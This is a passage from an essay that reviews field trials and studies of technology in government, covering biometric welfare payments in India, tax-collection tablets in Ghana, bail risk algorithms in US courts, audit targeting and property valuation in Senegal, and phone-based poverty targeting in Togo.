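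The telex was an old technology, and the forecasting program and the famous control room played no real part. The dispute stopped in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, not because of better coordination. The officials running the command centre agreed on an urgent goal and found out within hours whether a truck had arrived, but the country was bitterly divided over what its economy was for. Less than a year later, General Pinochet's coup ended the government and the project.

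### An agreed goal and a failing system

The 2000 and 2010 American censuses fit poorly with the idea that machines help where the goal is clear and mistakes show quickly. The job was the same one Hollerith's machines had done a century earlier, and the warnings came in plenty of time. In 1990 the Census Bureau used 21 machines built by its own engineers to scan a billion pages in 100 days. Then the Clinton administration pressed agencies to use private contractors. In 1996 the bureau closed the engineering division that had grown out of North's machine shop, and it hired the aerospace companies Lockheed Martin and TRW.

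The contractors replaced the 21 old machines with 162 scanners, but each old machine did the work of about 35 scanners, so the bureau could process pages at only about a quarter of the former speed. In a 1998 rehearsal the system crashed repeatedly, and staff had to stop it every fifteen minutes to clean dust off the lenses. Congress's auditors said more than once that the system was not ready. The bureau met its legal deadline only by rushing through the items needed to share out seats in Congress and leaving the other answers for a second pass. Lockheed Martin's contract grew from $49 million to $220 million, and TRW's from $188 million to $314 million.

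The bureau paid another defence contractor, Harris, to develop a handheld device for enumerators to use in the 2010 census. The auditors issued nine warnings about the management of contractors between 2004 and 2008. In 2008 the bureau gave up on using the devices to follow up households that had not replied, and returning to paper added as much as $3 billion to the cost. Brazil used 190,000 handheld devices, at less than $100 each, for its 2010 census, which had a much longer questionnaire.

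Ruggles and Magnuson blame privatisation. The contractors had no experience of censuses and did not consult the staff who had. They were also paid for whatever they spent, so delays and changes cost them little, and they had little reason to hurry even when mistakes showed up quickly. But the cost per household had been rising rapidly since 1970, well before the contracts, and part of the extra cost in 2000 came from a Supreme Court ruling that barred the bureau from using sampling to save money. Ruggles and Magnuson also feared that the 2020 census, which relied on contractors even more, would suffer a major computer failure. It did not, and most households that responded without a visit used the new website.

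Using contractors therefore does not always lead to trouble, and the bureau's more basic weakness in the 1990s may have been that it had few people left who could tell a good system from a bad one. The Social Security Administration had faced a similar problem when it bought its first large computer in 1955. Only six of its employees knew anything about programming, and experienced programmers were scarce everywhere. It decided that its programmers had to understand the agency's work, so it gave aptitude tests to every interested employee and trained the best of them. By July 1956 its staff, with IBM's help, had copied more than 100 million punched cards to magnetic tape and begun posting wages by computer, on schedule.

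## Field trials of digital payments, tax tools and staff monitoring

In the past twenty years, several governments have let researchers draw lots to decide which districts or officials would get a new tool first, so the researchers could compare them with those still waiting for it. No such comparison is possible for the IBM machines used to keep Americans' wage records in 1937. Most of the tools tested this way were for carrying out decisions that politicians had already made, such as paying pensions, collecting a property tax or getting staff to visit farmers.

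The two largest trials took place in India, and the same three economists ran both. In each, a state government began checking fingerprints before handing out benefits. Poor people in Andhra Pradesh ended up with more money, but in Jharkhand more than a million people went without food rations they were entitled to.

### Wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh

India guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, mostly manual jobs such as small irrigation projects. An official called a field assistant writes down who worked and how much, a local office types up the lists, and the state releases the wages. In Andhra Pradesh the money used to go to accounts at the post office, which was often far away. Many workers, especially those who could not read, gave their passbooks to the field assistant, who withdrew their cash and shared it out.

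This made stealing easy. If a woman had earned 100 rupees, the field assistant could report 150, give her 90 and keep 60. He could also report work by someone who had done none and keep the whole wage without that person knowing. Economists use the term leakage for public money that leaves the treasury but never reaches its intended recipients.

In 2010 the state relaunched a stalled scheme to use "smartcards" to pay these wages and its pensions for old people, widows and people with disabilities. Each card held its owner's fingerprints, usually on a chip. A handheld reader checked one fingerprint, chosen at random, before it approved a payment, and then printed a receipt. The state also hired banks to make the payments in place of post offices and village officials. The banks' partner firms found someone in each village, ideally an educated local woman unrelated to any official, to pay people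 near their homes. The banks earned a 2% commission on payments in villages that had switched to the new system.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, tested the scheme in eight districts with 19 million people. A lottery put 112 sub-districts first in line for it, 139 next and 45 last, so the researchers had two years to compare the first group with the last. They asked thousands of households what they had received and checked the answers against the government's payment records.

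After two years, only about half the payments in the early sub-districts were going to people with smartcards. The researchers compared whole sub-districts, including villages the scheme had not reached, so their results show the effect of a government's decision to introduce such a system, including the delays in rolling it out.

Workers in the early sub-districts spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment, a fifth less than the 112 minutes it took elsewhere. They were also paid six to ten days sooner. The usual wait was 34 days, although the law allows 14. Their earnings from the programme rose by 24% while government spending stayed about the same, so less money was going missing.

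It was harder to estimate how much leakage fell. Wages are recorded on job cards, and households with any cards hold 1.9 on average, so the payments on one card understate what the government has paid out in a family's name. When the researchers compared payments card by card, workers seemed to receive more than the government had sent. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the official payments, and estimated leakage at 30.7% in the late sub-districts and 18% in the early ones, a reduction of 41%. The correction adds considerable noise. Even if smartcards had done nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The 41% is therefore less certain than the finding that workers received more money without the government spending more on wages.

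Most of the gain went to people whose names officials had been using without their knowledge. In the late sub-districts, 26% of the job cards with official payments belonged to real households that reported receiving nothing. That share was about a third lower in the early sub-districts, where 49% of households had done some work for the programme, compared with 42% in the late ones. Field assistants who could no longer claim wages for people who hadn't worked apparently gave those people real work. The state had capped the budget, which probably stopped the assistants from making up their losses by inventing more workers.

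Because the lottery covered the whole package, it cannot separate the effect of the fingerprint check from that of the new payment agents. To get some idea of each effect, the researchers compared people within the early sub-districts. In villages with the new agents, people with and without cards saved the same amount of time, about 33 minutes per payment, but leakage fell only among people with cards. This suggests that the agents sped up payments and the fingerprint check reduced theft. The evidence is weaker than the lottery's because people who signed up for cards may have differed in other ways, for instance by working more often.

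People who had missed the enrolment drive, or whose fingerprints did not scan, could still collect their cash without a smartcard, from the same agent against a paper list. This left a loophole. About 11% of the households with official payments did not exist or had moved away for good, and the smartcards made no clear difference to that figure. Muralidharan and his colleagues at first considered the loophole a design flaw, but later suspected that it explained why they could find no group of recipients that had lost out.

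The new system cost about $4 million a year for the work programme and $2.3 million for pensions. The researchers estimate that it reduced leakage by $38.5 million in the work programme and $3.2 million in pensions. They also valued the workers' time at June farm wages, about 20 rupees an hour, so the 22 minutes saved on each payment were worth 7.3 rupees. Over all the payments in the eight districts, that comes to $4.5 million a year, enough to cover the cost of the work programme's new system. But the state's spending on benefits did not fall, because the money moved from officials to workers. In the government's own accounts, the system cost about $6 million a year and saved nothing.

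The government nearly scrapped the smartcard scheme in 2013. Political leaders heard about the cards largely from local officials, who were losing income because of them and passed on far more complaints than praise. But in the survey, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners who had used or signed up for the cards preferred the new system. The state kept the scheme, partly because of these results. Shulman hoped that AI advisers would help leaders get around subordinates who have reasons to distort the news. Here a household survey did this, because the interviewers did not report to the officials.

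In VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* (2017), the economists warned against reading too much into results from one state, since Andhra Pradesh had better administration than many others and its leaders had put a lot of effort into the project. By then the national finance ministry had cited the trial when it argued for fingerprint checks in all anti-poverty programmes, according to J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*.

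### Food rations in Jharkhand

The eastern Indian state of Jharkhand came 17th of 19 major states in a ranking of governance. Like the rest of the country, it sells subsidised grain through licensed shops. Each member of an eligible household may buy 5 kilograms a month for two or three rupees a kilogram, 80–90% below the market price. A dealer who withholds grain can therefore sell it for several times what his customers would have paid. By one estimate, 44% of Jharkhand's grain did not reach its intended recipients in 2011–12.

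The state tried to stop this in two stages, and *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) evaluated each separately. From August 2016 the state put electronic readers in the shops. Each family had to link its ration card to the Aadhaar number, India's national identity number, of at least one member, and a linked member had to scan a finger at every purchase. If three scans failed, the system could send a password to the person's mobile phone, but dealers had no effective way to override the machine. A lottery determined which 87 sub-districts got the readers early and which 45 got them later. Within six months, more than 90% of households in the early group said their dealer was using one, whereas Andhra Pradesh had reached only half its payments in two years.

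The fingerprint readers did not reduce leakage. The state was still sending each shop its full allotment, so dealers kept the grain when a customer left with nothing. Ghost beneficiaries, the kind of fraud that fingerprint checks detect best, also accounted for at most 3% of the cards.

Customers, meanwhile, made twice as many wasted trips to the shop, about one every four months instead of one every eight, and their total cost of collecting rations rose by 17%. The share of households that got nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which the researchers scale up to nearly 300,000 people. The losses were concentrated among the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand, whose chance of getting nothing rose by ten percentage points. These households tended to be poorer and less educated. Exclusion errors, in which people are denied benefits they are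 entitled to, were no more common where the mobile signal was weak, contrary to what many critics had feared.

In July 2017 the state began the second stage, reconciliation. It used the readers' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and subtracted that from the next delivery. In the researchers' example, a dealer receives his full allotment every month and gives out 85% of it. After eight months he should have 120% of a month's supply in his storeroom, so the state sends him nothing and expects him to serve customers from stock. If he has already sold that grain on the market, his customers go hungry or pay the full price elsewhere.

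The state counted every month since a shop had received its reader, so shops that got readers early had to account for more grain. By the end of June, the records showed an average of 7,715 kilograms of undistributed grain in these shops, compared with 3,346 in the others.

| Sub-districts | Months of records counted | Fall in value of grain sent, first month | Share of that fall borne by recipients | Average fall over four months | Share of that fall borne by recipients |
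|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early readers | 11 | 37% | 34% | 17% | 49% |
| Late readers | 2 | 19% | 22% | 9% | 34% |

Muralidharan and his colleagues count the rest of each fall as reduced leakage. They estimate that 1.2 to 1.7 million additional people received nothing in July 2017, and that 1.5 to 2 million lost their rations at some point, including those who lost out in the first stage. Dealers and customers complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months, then brought it back the following year.

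The records became less reliable once they affected deliveries. If a customer signed for less than her full ration, the shop would receive less the next month and have less to share with her. This gave her a reason to sign for grain she had not received, and households did report getting less than the readers had logged in their names.

The researchers think the harm came mostly from how the state managed the change. They used the lottery to estimate that, if every dealer had started with no recorded stock, leakage would have fallen by about three quarters without hurting customers on average. This is a projection from shops with larger and smaller recorded stocks, because no shop went through such a reform.

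### The dispute over the Jharkhand results

Jean Drèze, an economist who has studied India's food programmes for decades, had surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand with three colleagues and concluded in 2017 that the fingerprint checks had caused "pain without gain". The first stage of the larger study supported this conclusion. In September 2020, however, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accused the study's researchers of misleading the public about the second stage. The researchers had written in newspaper articles and on Twitter that leakage went down, in ways that suggested the lottery had shown this. But the lottery had shown no reduction from the fingerprint checks. The reduction appeared only when the researchers compared the months before and after reconciliation began, and the state had abandoned reconciliation after four months.

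Drèze and colleagues also doubted that the reduction was real. They described it as the state recovering some of its past losses, with half of the burden falling on customers. Their objection has some merit, because the study measures leakage as the difference between the grain a shop receives and the grain its customers report getting. Suppose a shop receives 100 sacks, sells 80 and stores 20. The study counts the 20 as leakage. If the shop receives 60 the next month and again sells 80, the measured leakage is minus 20, although the dealer has stolen nothing in either month. Some of the improvement in July 2017 must have come from dealers using up stored grain, which could happen only once.

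Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar conceded in their reply that they should have made clear which results came from the lottery, but they defended the finding. Deliveries and leakage had been steady for months and fell abruptly in July, while sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no such drop. The fall was also larger in the randomly chosen sub-districts that got readers early. Even before reconciliation started, dealers there expected the going bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, presumably because they thought a shop would soon be less profitable.

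This is strong evidence that reconciliation put pressure on the dealers, but much weaker evidence of how a permanent policy would work. The two sides also disagreed about which months to look at. Muralidharan and colleagues emphasised the first month, because the state was then still following its own rules. In that month, recipients bore about a third of the cut in the sub-districts with early readers. Drèze and his co-authors preferred the four-month average, in which recipients bore about half.

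Their most important objection was to the idea that a government must accept some exclusion to reduce corruption. Household surveys from the 2000s had put leakage in Jharkhand's ration system at 80–85%. It had fallen to about 20% before shops in the trial's comparison areas got fingerprint readers. They attributed the fall to wider coverage, computerised records open to anyone, and people's growing knowledge of what they were owed. These measures helped reduce theft and exclusion at the same time. The state then cancelled hundreds of thousands of ration cards that had no Aadhaar number, calling them fake. Muralidharan and his colleagues found that 88% of the cancelled cards they examined belonged to real households. Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, was from one of the families without a card.

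Drèze and his co-authors would prefer smartcards like those in Andhra Pradesh, which can keep the same records without checking a distant database. The researchers who ran the trials agree that reconciliation does not need such a check, but they think the choice of technology mattered less than what each government wanted. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve things for recipients, so it accepted manual payments and let the savings go to workers. Jharkhand wanted to save money, and 44% of people surveyed there had a favourable opinion of the reform.

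### Finding and filing taxes

Rich countries find tax evaders largely by checking what people declare against reports from their employers and banks. Jensen and Weigel (2026), in *No Taxation without Administration*, point out that many developing countries, where most business is informal, still cannot do this. Local governments in Ghana often cannot even find the taxpayer. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, surveyed all 216 local governments and found that in the average district only 27% of properties had a number on a named street. One bill was addressed to "Opposite Presec School". Fewer than half of the property-tax bills were delivered, and owners paid 30% of those that were.

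In 2021 the researchers ran a trial in Madina, a relatively well-off urban municipality, with 56 collectors who each had about 145 bills to deliver in six weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, got a tablet that showed their own position and that of each property on a map. The tablet gave no directions and, unlike software that chooses whom to audit, did not suggest which owners were worth pursuing. By the end of the campaign the collectors with tablets had delivered 27% more bills than the others and collected 103% more tax, about 1,685 cedis each compared with 829.

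Revenue rose four times as much as deliveries, which better navigation does not obviously explain. Owners in the two groups had similar opinions of the government and of their chances of getting away without paying. Collectors worked the same hours with or without tablets, but those with tablets spent 63% less time on each delivery. They used the time they saved to go back to owners, talk to them for longer and find out who had the money to pay, and then concentrated on those people. The researchers' mathematical model of how collectors divide their time accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the rise in revenue and the rise in deliveries.

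Some collectors probably used their new knowledge, or their extra time, for themselves. In areas without tablets, 14% of households thought that collectors asked for unofficial payments or pocketed tax money, and in areas with tablets the figure was almost 12 percentage points higher. Researchers had to ask about bribes indirectly, so these figures reflect households' suspicions. The bribes were much smaller than the extra tax, but the International Growth Centre's *The promise and pitfall of technology* reports that the additional bribes came particularly from poorer households. The tablets were meant to issue digital receipts and let supervisors follow payments as they happened, but those features were not working in time, so the tablets made collectors' work easier without giving their superiors a better view of it.

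The doubling of revenue is based on only 56 people, though revenue rose by a similar 79% in a smaller pilot in 2019. The researchers accounted for the cost of running the tablets but not the cost of building the digital property register they rely on, which a poor district would have to pay for first.

Companies in Tajikistan used to submit their tax declarations in person, which gave inspectors a regular opportunity to bargain with them. Online filing removed that contact. For *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (2022), Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen gave a randomly chosen group of firms training and practical help with filing online. Those that switched saved about five hours a month, but on average they did not pay significantly more tax or significantly less in bribes.

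The average combined two opposite changes. Firms that had seemed likely to be evading tax before the trial paid about twice as much tax once they filed online, probably because they had been colluding with inspectors. Firms that had seemed honest paid less tax than before and fewer bribes, which suggests that inspectors had been extorting money from them. If so, online filing made the system fairer without raising more revenue. This explanation is an inference from the changes in payments, since nobody observed the inspectors at work.

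### Keeping track of staff in the field

Many officials work out of their superiors' sight, including the government agents in Paraguay who travel around the countryside advising small farmers. Their supervisors have had little idea whether they make their visits. When the agriculture ministry gave some of these agents mobile phones that reported their location, the share of farmers who had received a visit in the previous week rose by about six percentage points, or roughly a fifth (Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Nicholas Li and Laura Schechter, *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, 2021).

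Before the lottery, the researchers also asked each supervisor which agents should get phones first, to learn whether supervisors could tell who needed watching. The agents the supervisors picked responded more strongly to the phones than the rest, so the supervisors knew something useful that the ministry in the capital did not. This is Hayek's argument on a small scale, and here it favours letting the local manager decide who gets the technology. The advantage of local choice shrinks as the ministry buys more phones, and disappears if every agent gets one.

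Knowing where an agent is does not guarantee that anyone will act on the information. Muralidharan and colleagues contrast two earlier trials in India. In schools run by a charity, teachers had to take time-stamped photographs to prove they had come to work, and their pay depended on their attendance. They came more often, and their pupils did better in tests. A similar scheme for nurses also began under a charity, but people who benefited from the old arrangement undermined it after the government took over. The government was less willing than the charity to enforce the rules, though the technology was no worse.

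### What had to change besides the technology

Organisations sometimes buy computers for years with little benefit, partly because they also need other reforms, such as new rules or incentives. Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton (2010), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, found this pattern in American police departments between 1987 and 2003. Buying more computers did not by itself help departments solve more crimes or reduce crime. The gains came where departments also reorganised along the lines of CompStat, a New York system in which police chiefs regularly question local commanders about the latest crime figures and move officers accordingly.

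This was not a trial, and chiefs who reorganise their departments may also be better managers in other ways. A department with good computers may also record crimes that others miss, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, the finding fits the Indian evidence. The first stage in Jharkhand produced detailed records of every sale, but the state did not yet use them to change what it sent to the shops, and leakage did not change. Andhra Pradesh reformed its payment agents as part of the same package as the cards, and that reform probably accounts for the time workers saved.

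A complementary reform can also do harm, as reconciliation did when the state applied it to months of missing grain. The people who suffered in both stages had no other way to get their rations when the machine rejected them or the shop was empty. A fallback is the obvious remedy, but an official who is allowed to pay people without a fingerprint can also pay people who do not exist. Andhra Pradesh accepted that risk, and many nonexistent recipients stayed on its books. Muralidharan and colleagues cite later research in one of its districts, Krishna, where shops used Aadhaar checks for food rations but had several ways to override them. Few people there reported losing their rations because of a failed check. The researchers also suggest that a government could confirm the list of recipients from time to time instead of checking everyone's fingerprints at every purchase.

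Staff can usually undermine the system they operate, so it matters whether they gain from making it work. The banks in Andhra Pradesh earned their 2% only after a village had switched over. Ghana's collectors kept 8% of what they brought in, with or without a tablet, so those who collected twice as much earned about twice the commission. The trial did not test how collectors on a flat salary would have used the time they saved. Commissions also reward only what is measured, and Ghana's did not stop the bribes.

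Field assistants in Andhra Pradesh gained nothing from the smartcards. Leakage there was still 18% after two years, and Muralidharan and his colleagues suspect that the remaining opportunities to steal are one reason the field assistants kept organising work at all. A sudden, complete crackdown might have led them to stop, and the workers would have lost their wages. Jharkhand's dealers had much more to lose at once, and they passed part of the loss on to customers who had no other shop to go to. Instant checks against a central database make it possible to let customers use any shop, which would weaken the dealers' hold over them.

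Governments can also find out more cheaply whether a reform is hurting people. Muralidharan and his colleagues recommend that officials regularly phone a representative sample of recipients to ask whether they have received their benefits. In Jharkhand, only the household survey showed how many people had gone without grain. The state's accounts in July 2017 showed that it was sending out less, and officials often cited the saving as proof that corruption had fallen.

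## Tests of predictive algorithms in official decisions

Fingerprint readers and tax collectors' tablets helped governments carry out decisions, whereas predictive algorithms affect the decisions themselves. Researchers can run an algorithm on old cases and work out what would have happened if officials had always followed it. They can also study the decisions of officials who see its scores. The gap between the two results shows how much of the algorithm's potential benefit depends on the people who use it.

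### Bail decisions on paper

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within minutes whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many places the law lets the judge consider only whether the defendant, if released, will fail to come to court or commit a new crime. The judge is not supposed to consider guilt or punishment. Because the decision rests only on a prediction and courts record what happened next, bail is an unusually good subject for testing predictive algorithms.

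Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The program used the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record, but not race. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

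It is harder to prove that the program would have done better overall. When the program would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, researchers cannot know what he would have done at home. The judge may also have had a good reason to jail him that is missing from the file, such as a threat he made in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although the court's rota gives them similar cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 misbehave, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 misbehave. The program then selects the 100 defendants with the highest scores among the lenient judge's 900 to be jailed instead. If 45 of those 100 were among the people who misbehaved, 800 defendants remain free and 90 of them misbehave.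 That is 22 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number released. The researchers did not have to guess how any of these defendants would behave if released, because the lenient judge had released all 900.

This comparison can test only decisions to jail more people. To estimate the effect of replacing judges altogether, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved roughly like released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the program could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. Misconduct here means failure to appear in court, which was what counted under New York law. Both figures assume that the court always followed the program.

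### Judges with the scores in front of them

In American courts, judges who receive risk scores may override them, and they often do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that a defendant will miss court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

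A judge may override the program because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant, or because she thinks the court should jail fewer people. Only the first is a disagreement about prediction. To separate them, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. In symbols, they calculated

Δ = M(judge) − M(program)

where M(judge) is the share of her released defendants who misbehaved, and M(program) is the share who would have misbehaved if she had released the same number of people but picked those with the lowest scores. If she follows the program's ranking and is simply more lenient than its designers, Δ is zero. If Δ is positive, her own judgement has made the decisions less accurate.

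M(program) is partly unknown, because judges jailed some people with low scores. The researchers estimated it from differences between judges, who again received cases more or less at random. For example, among defendants below a certain score, one judge might release 80%, of whom 12% misbehave, and another might release 90%, of whom 13% misbehave. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who released everyone gives 14%. This is an extrapolation, though the researchers got similar results when they drew the line in other ways.

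On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the program, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the program. They used the file in the same way as their colleagues, but the study suggests they did better because they made better use of information the program lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use or ability to pay. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, and told the researchers that demographic factors, including race, mattered more to them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became harsher towards unrelated defendants, and their release rate fell by as much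 as 12 percentage points.

Some judges therefore do have the useful local knowledge that Hayek attributed to the "man on the spot", but most who believe they have it do not. The strong judges are also hard to identify in advance. Strong and weak judges had similar politics and years of experience, and the one notable difference was that the strong ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could let only its best judges override the program, but it would first need years of records to find them, and would then have to tell the others that they could not override it.

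Comparing judges with a program is a fair test of skill only if both pursue the same aim. Bail law comes close to guaranteeing this, but sentencing law does not. Virginia gives judges a risk score for people convicted of drug and property crimes, so they can keep the least dangerous out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient toward young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they think young people are less to blame for their crimes.

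The judges probably did this deliberately rather than because they misjudged risk. The score measured one aim of sentencing, and they were weighing it against others. Farrell and Shalizi say bureaucracies make this kind of trade-off all the time. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the score. Imprisonment would have fallen somewhat, but young people would have become much more likely to go to prison relative to older people, which many Virginians would not consider an improvement. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found that 46% of eligible offenders in 2016 scored as low risk, and many of them still went to jail or prison.

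Scores can also affect decisions without telling officials anything new. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a defendant's risk score. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, report that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little and the judges gradually returned to their old habits over the next few years. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses the fact that judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases to estimate the effect of the recommendation itself. The paper finds that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases, over and above any effect of the score.

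Her explanation is that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for judges, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. This supports the part of Shulman's argument that trusted advice would protect officials who took sensible risks. But judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew.

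Fear of blame can also push judges towards harshness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed in the meantime, so following the algorithm more closely did not make their decisions more accurate.

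All of these studies rely on accidents of timing or assignment, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether the judge saw the score in each case. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that showing the judge the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did next. A later analysis of the same trial by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the score did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the program would have made them less accurate.

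That seems to contradict the finding from the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies count errors differently. The Wisconsin analysis counts it as an error to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and the program's recommendations there tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues hold the number of releases fixed, so their measure doesn't penalize a program for being too strict overall. The programs also differed, since the mid-Atlantic city had developed its own and updated it several times. A program that ranks people well can still recommend jail for too many of them, so a court considering buying one needs to know both how well it ranks people and how strict it is.

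### Choosing whom to audit in Senegal

Tax inspectors make a similar prediction when they choose which firms to examine. Until 2018, Senegal's inspectors chose all their own cases. The tax administration then agreed to let a computer choose about half of them. Inspectors knew which cases they had chosen themselves. A few of the other cases were drawn at random, and inspectors could not tell these from the computer's choices.

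The risk score described in *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) combined firms' tax declarations with records from customs, state contracts and trading partners. Four indicators measured discrepancies, such as reported sales lower than a firm's imports and government contracts implied. Six measured anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. Firms got more points the further out of line they were, and discrepancies counted for more than anomalies because a low profit margin may only mean bad management. A firm's score was its total points over the past four years. The researchers chose this simple formula over machine learning so that inspectors could see why a firm was on the list, and because there were few digitised audits to learn from.

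*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that tax audits chosen by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits chosen by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The estimated size of the gap has varied between versions. In the 2022 draft, which used partial data, the two methods found similar amounts. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who check such calculations for the World Bank, reran the code and reproduced every result in the main text, so the latest figure is at least not a calculation error. The direction of the gap seems more reliable than its exact size.

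Some of the shortfall may be due to inspectors putting less effort into the computer's cases. The researchers did not change inspectors' pay or promotion, and inspectors had little reason to work hard on a case that someone else had picked. Inspectors' preferences also played a part. In the early data, they chose firms with sales about 53% larger than those the computer chose, and large firms yield large fines. The computer treated unusually low declared sales as suspicious.

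Bachas and colleagues put more weight on inspectors' expertise and on the lack of data. Third-party records covered only about 28% of taxpayers. In the draft results, the algorithm was better than inspectors at finding evaders among firms with such records, and worse among the rest, where an inspector might know a good deal from experience. In the researchers' later simulation, a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) takes a more ambitious approach, using Pakistani tax returns to estimate what an audit would recover, how much more tax the person would pay in later years, and what the audit would cost. That test used past records, and in practice inspectors may again prefer their own choices.

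### Property values in Dakar and fake firms in India

Senegal also provides one of the clearest successes. Its tax administration held its first digital property census in Dakar between 2021 and 2023. Few sales or rental contracts are on record there, so officials had to guess what each building would rent for. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports a trial covering 94 neighbourhoods and more than 41,600 properties. In half of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, officials used their own judgement. In the others, a program calculated the value from satellite images and features that officials had recorded. The researchers also applied a version that used only remote data, and compared all three methods with certified professional assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

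| How the property was valued | Average distance from the assessor's value, compared with officials' judgement | Tax rate that the most valuable fifth would actually face |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | – | 1.7% |
| Program using officials' notes and satellite images | 45% smaller | 5.2% |
| Program using remote data only | 56% smaller | 6.6% |
| Rate implied by the tax code | – | 8.6% |

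Under the officials' valuations, the cheapest fifth of properties faced a rate of 3.8%, more than twice the rate for the most expensive fifth. Bribery is an unlikely explanation, because the officials undervalued expensive buildings just as much when they were shown photographs and had nothing to gain. They also valued the same building 31% lower if the caption on its photograph said that the owner was retired. They did not know the market, and more training or experience would have made little difference. The version of the algorithm that used their notes did worse than the one without them because some of the notes were wrong.

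Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the contrast with the audit trial to the quality of the information available to the programs and the staff. The program in Dakar learned from nearly 5,000 professional valuations, but the audit program had no list of Senegal's tax evaders to learn from. The audit program also competed with highly skilled inspectors, whereas the census relied on field staff without an assessor's training. Governments with good examples of the right answer and inexperienced staff probably have the most to gain from such a program.

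The officials' one advantage was that they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest homes, especially when they had met the owner, so the researchers suggest letting officials value the bottom fifth. The program raised the amount of tax assessed by 68%, but only about 9% of owners in the area had been paying at all. The survey evidence that taxpayers do not mind an algorithm comes from hypothetical bills.

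Better predictions are also of little use if nobody acts on them. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes a program used in India to find firms that exist only to generate false tax credits. When inspectors visited the firms on its list, 53% were fake, compared with 38% under the usual method. Yet officials did not cancel more fake firms or cancel them faster, partly because they lacked the staff for enforcement, and tax revenue did not rise. Nearly half the suspected firms were real businesses, so it was very important that inspectors visited them before anyone closed them down.

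### Finding the poor in Togo

When the pandemic closed markets in 2020, Togo's government wanted to give people cash, but it had no register of the poor and could not send interviewers from house to house. Its programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers, mainly in the capital, whom it identified from the occupations on voter records. To extend Novissi to the countryside, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers led by Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, who published their results in *Nature* in 2022.

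Researchers used satellite images and survey data to pick the 100 poorest cantons in Togo. They telephoned several thousand people, asked what they owned and consumed, and, with permission, matched the answers to records of their calls, texts and mobile payments. A program learned which patterns of phone use were associated with poverty and estimated the consumption of every other subscriber in those cantons. People with an estimate below about $1.25 a day could receive money on their phones, with no official involved.

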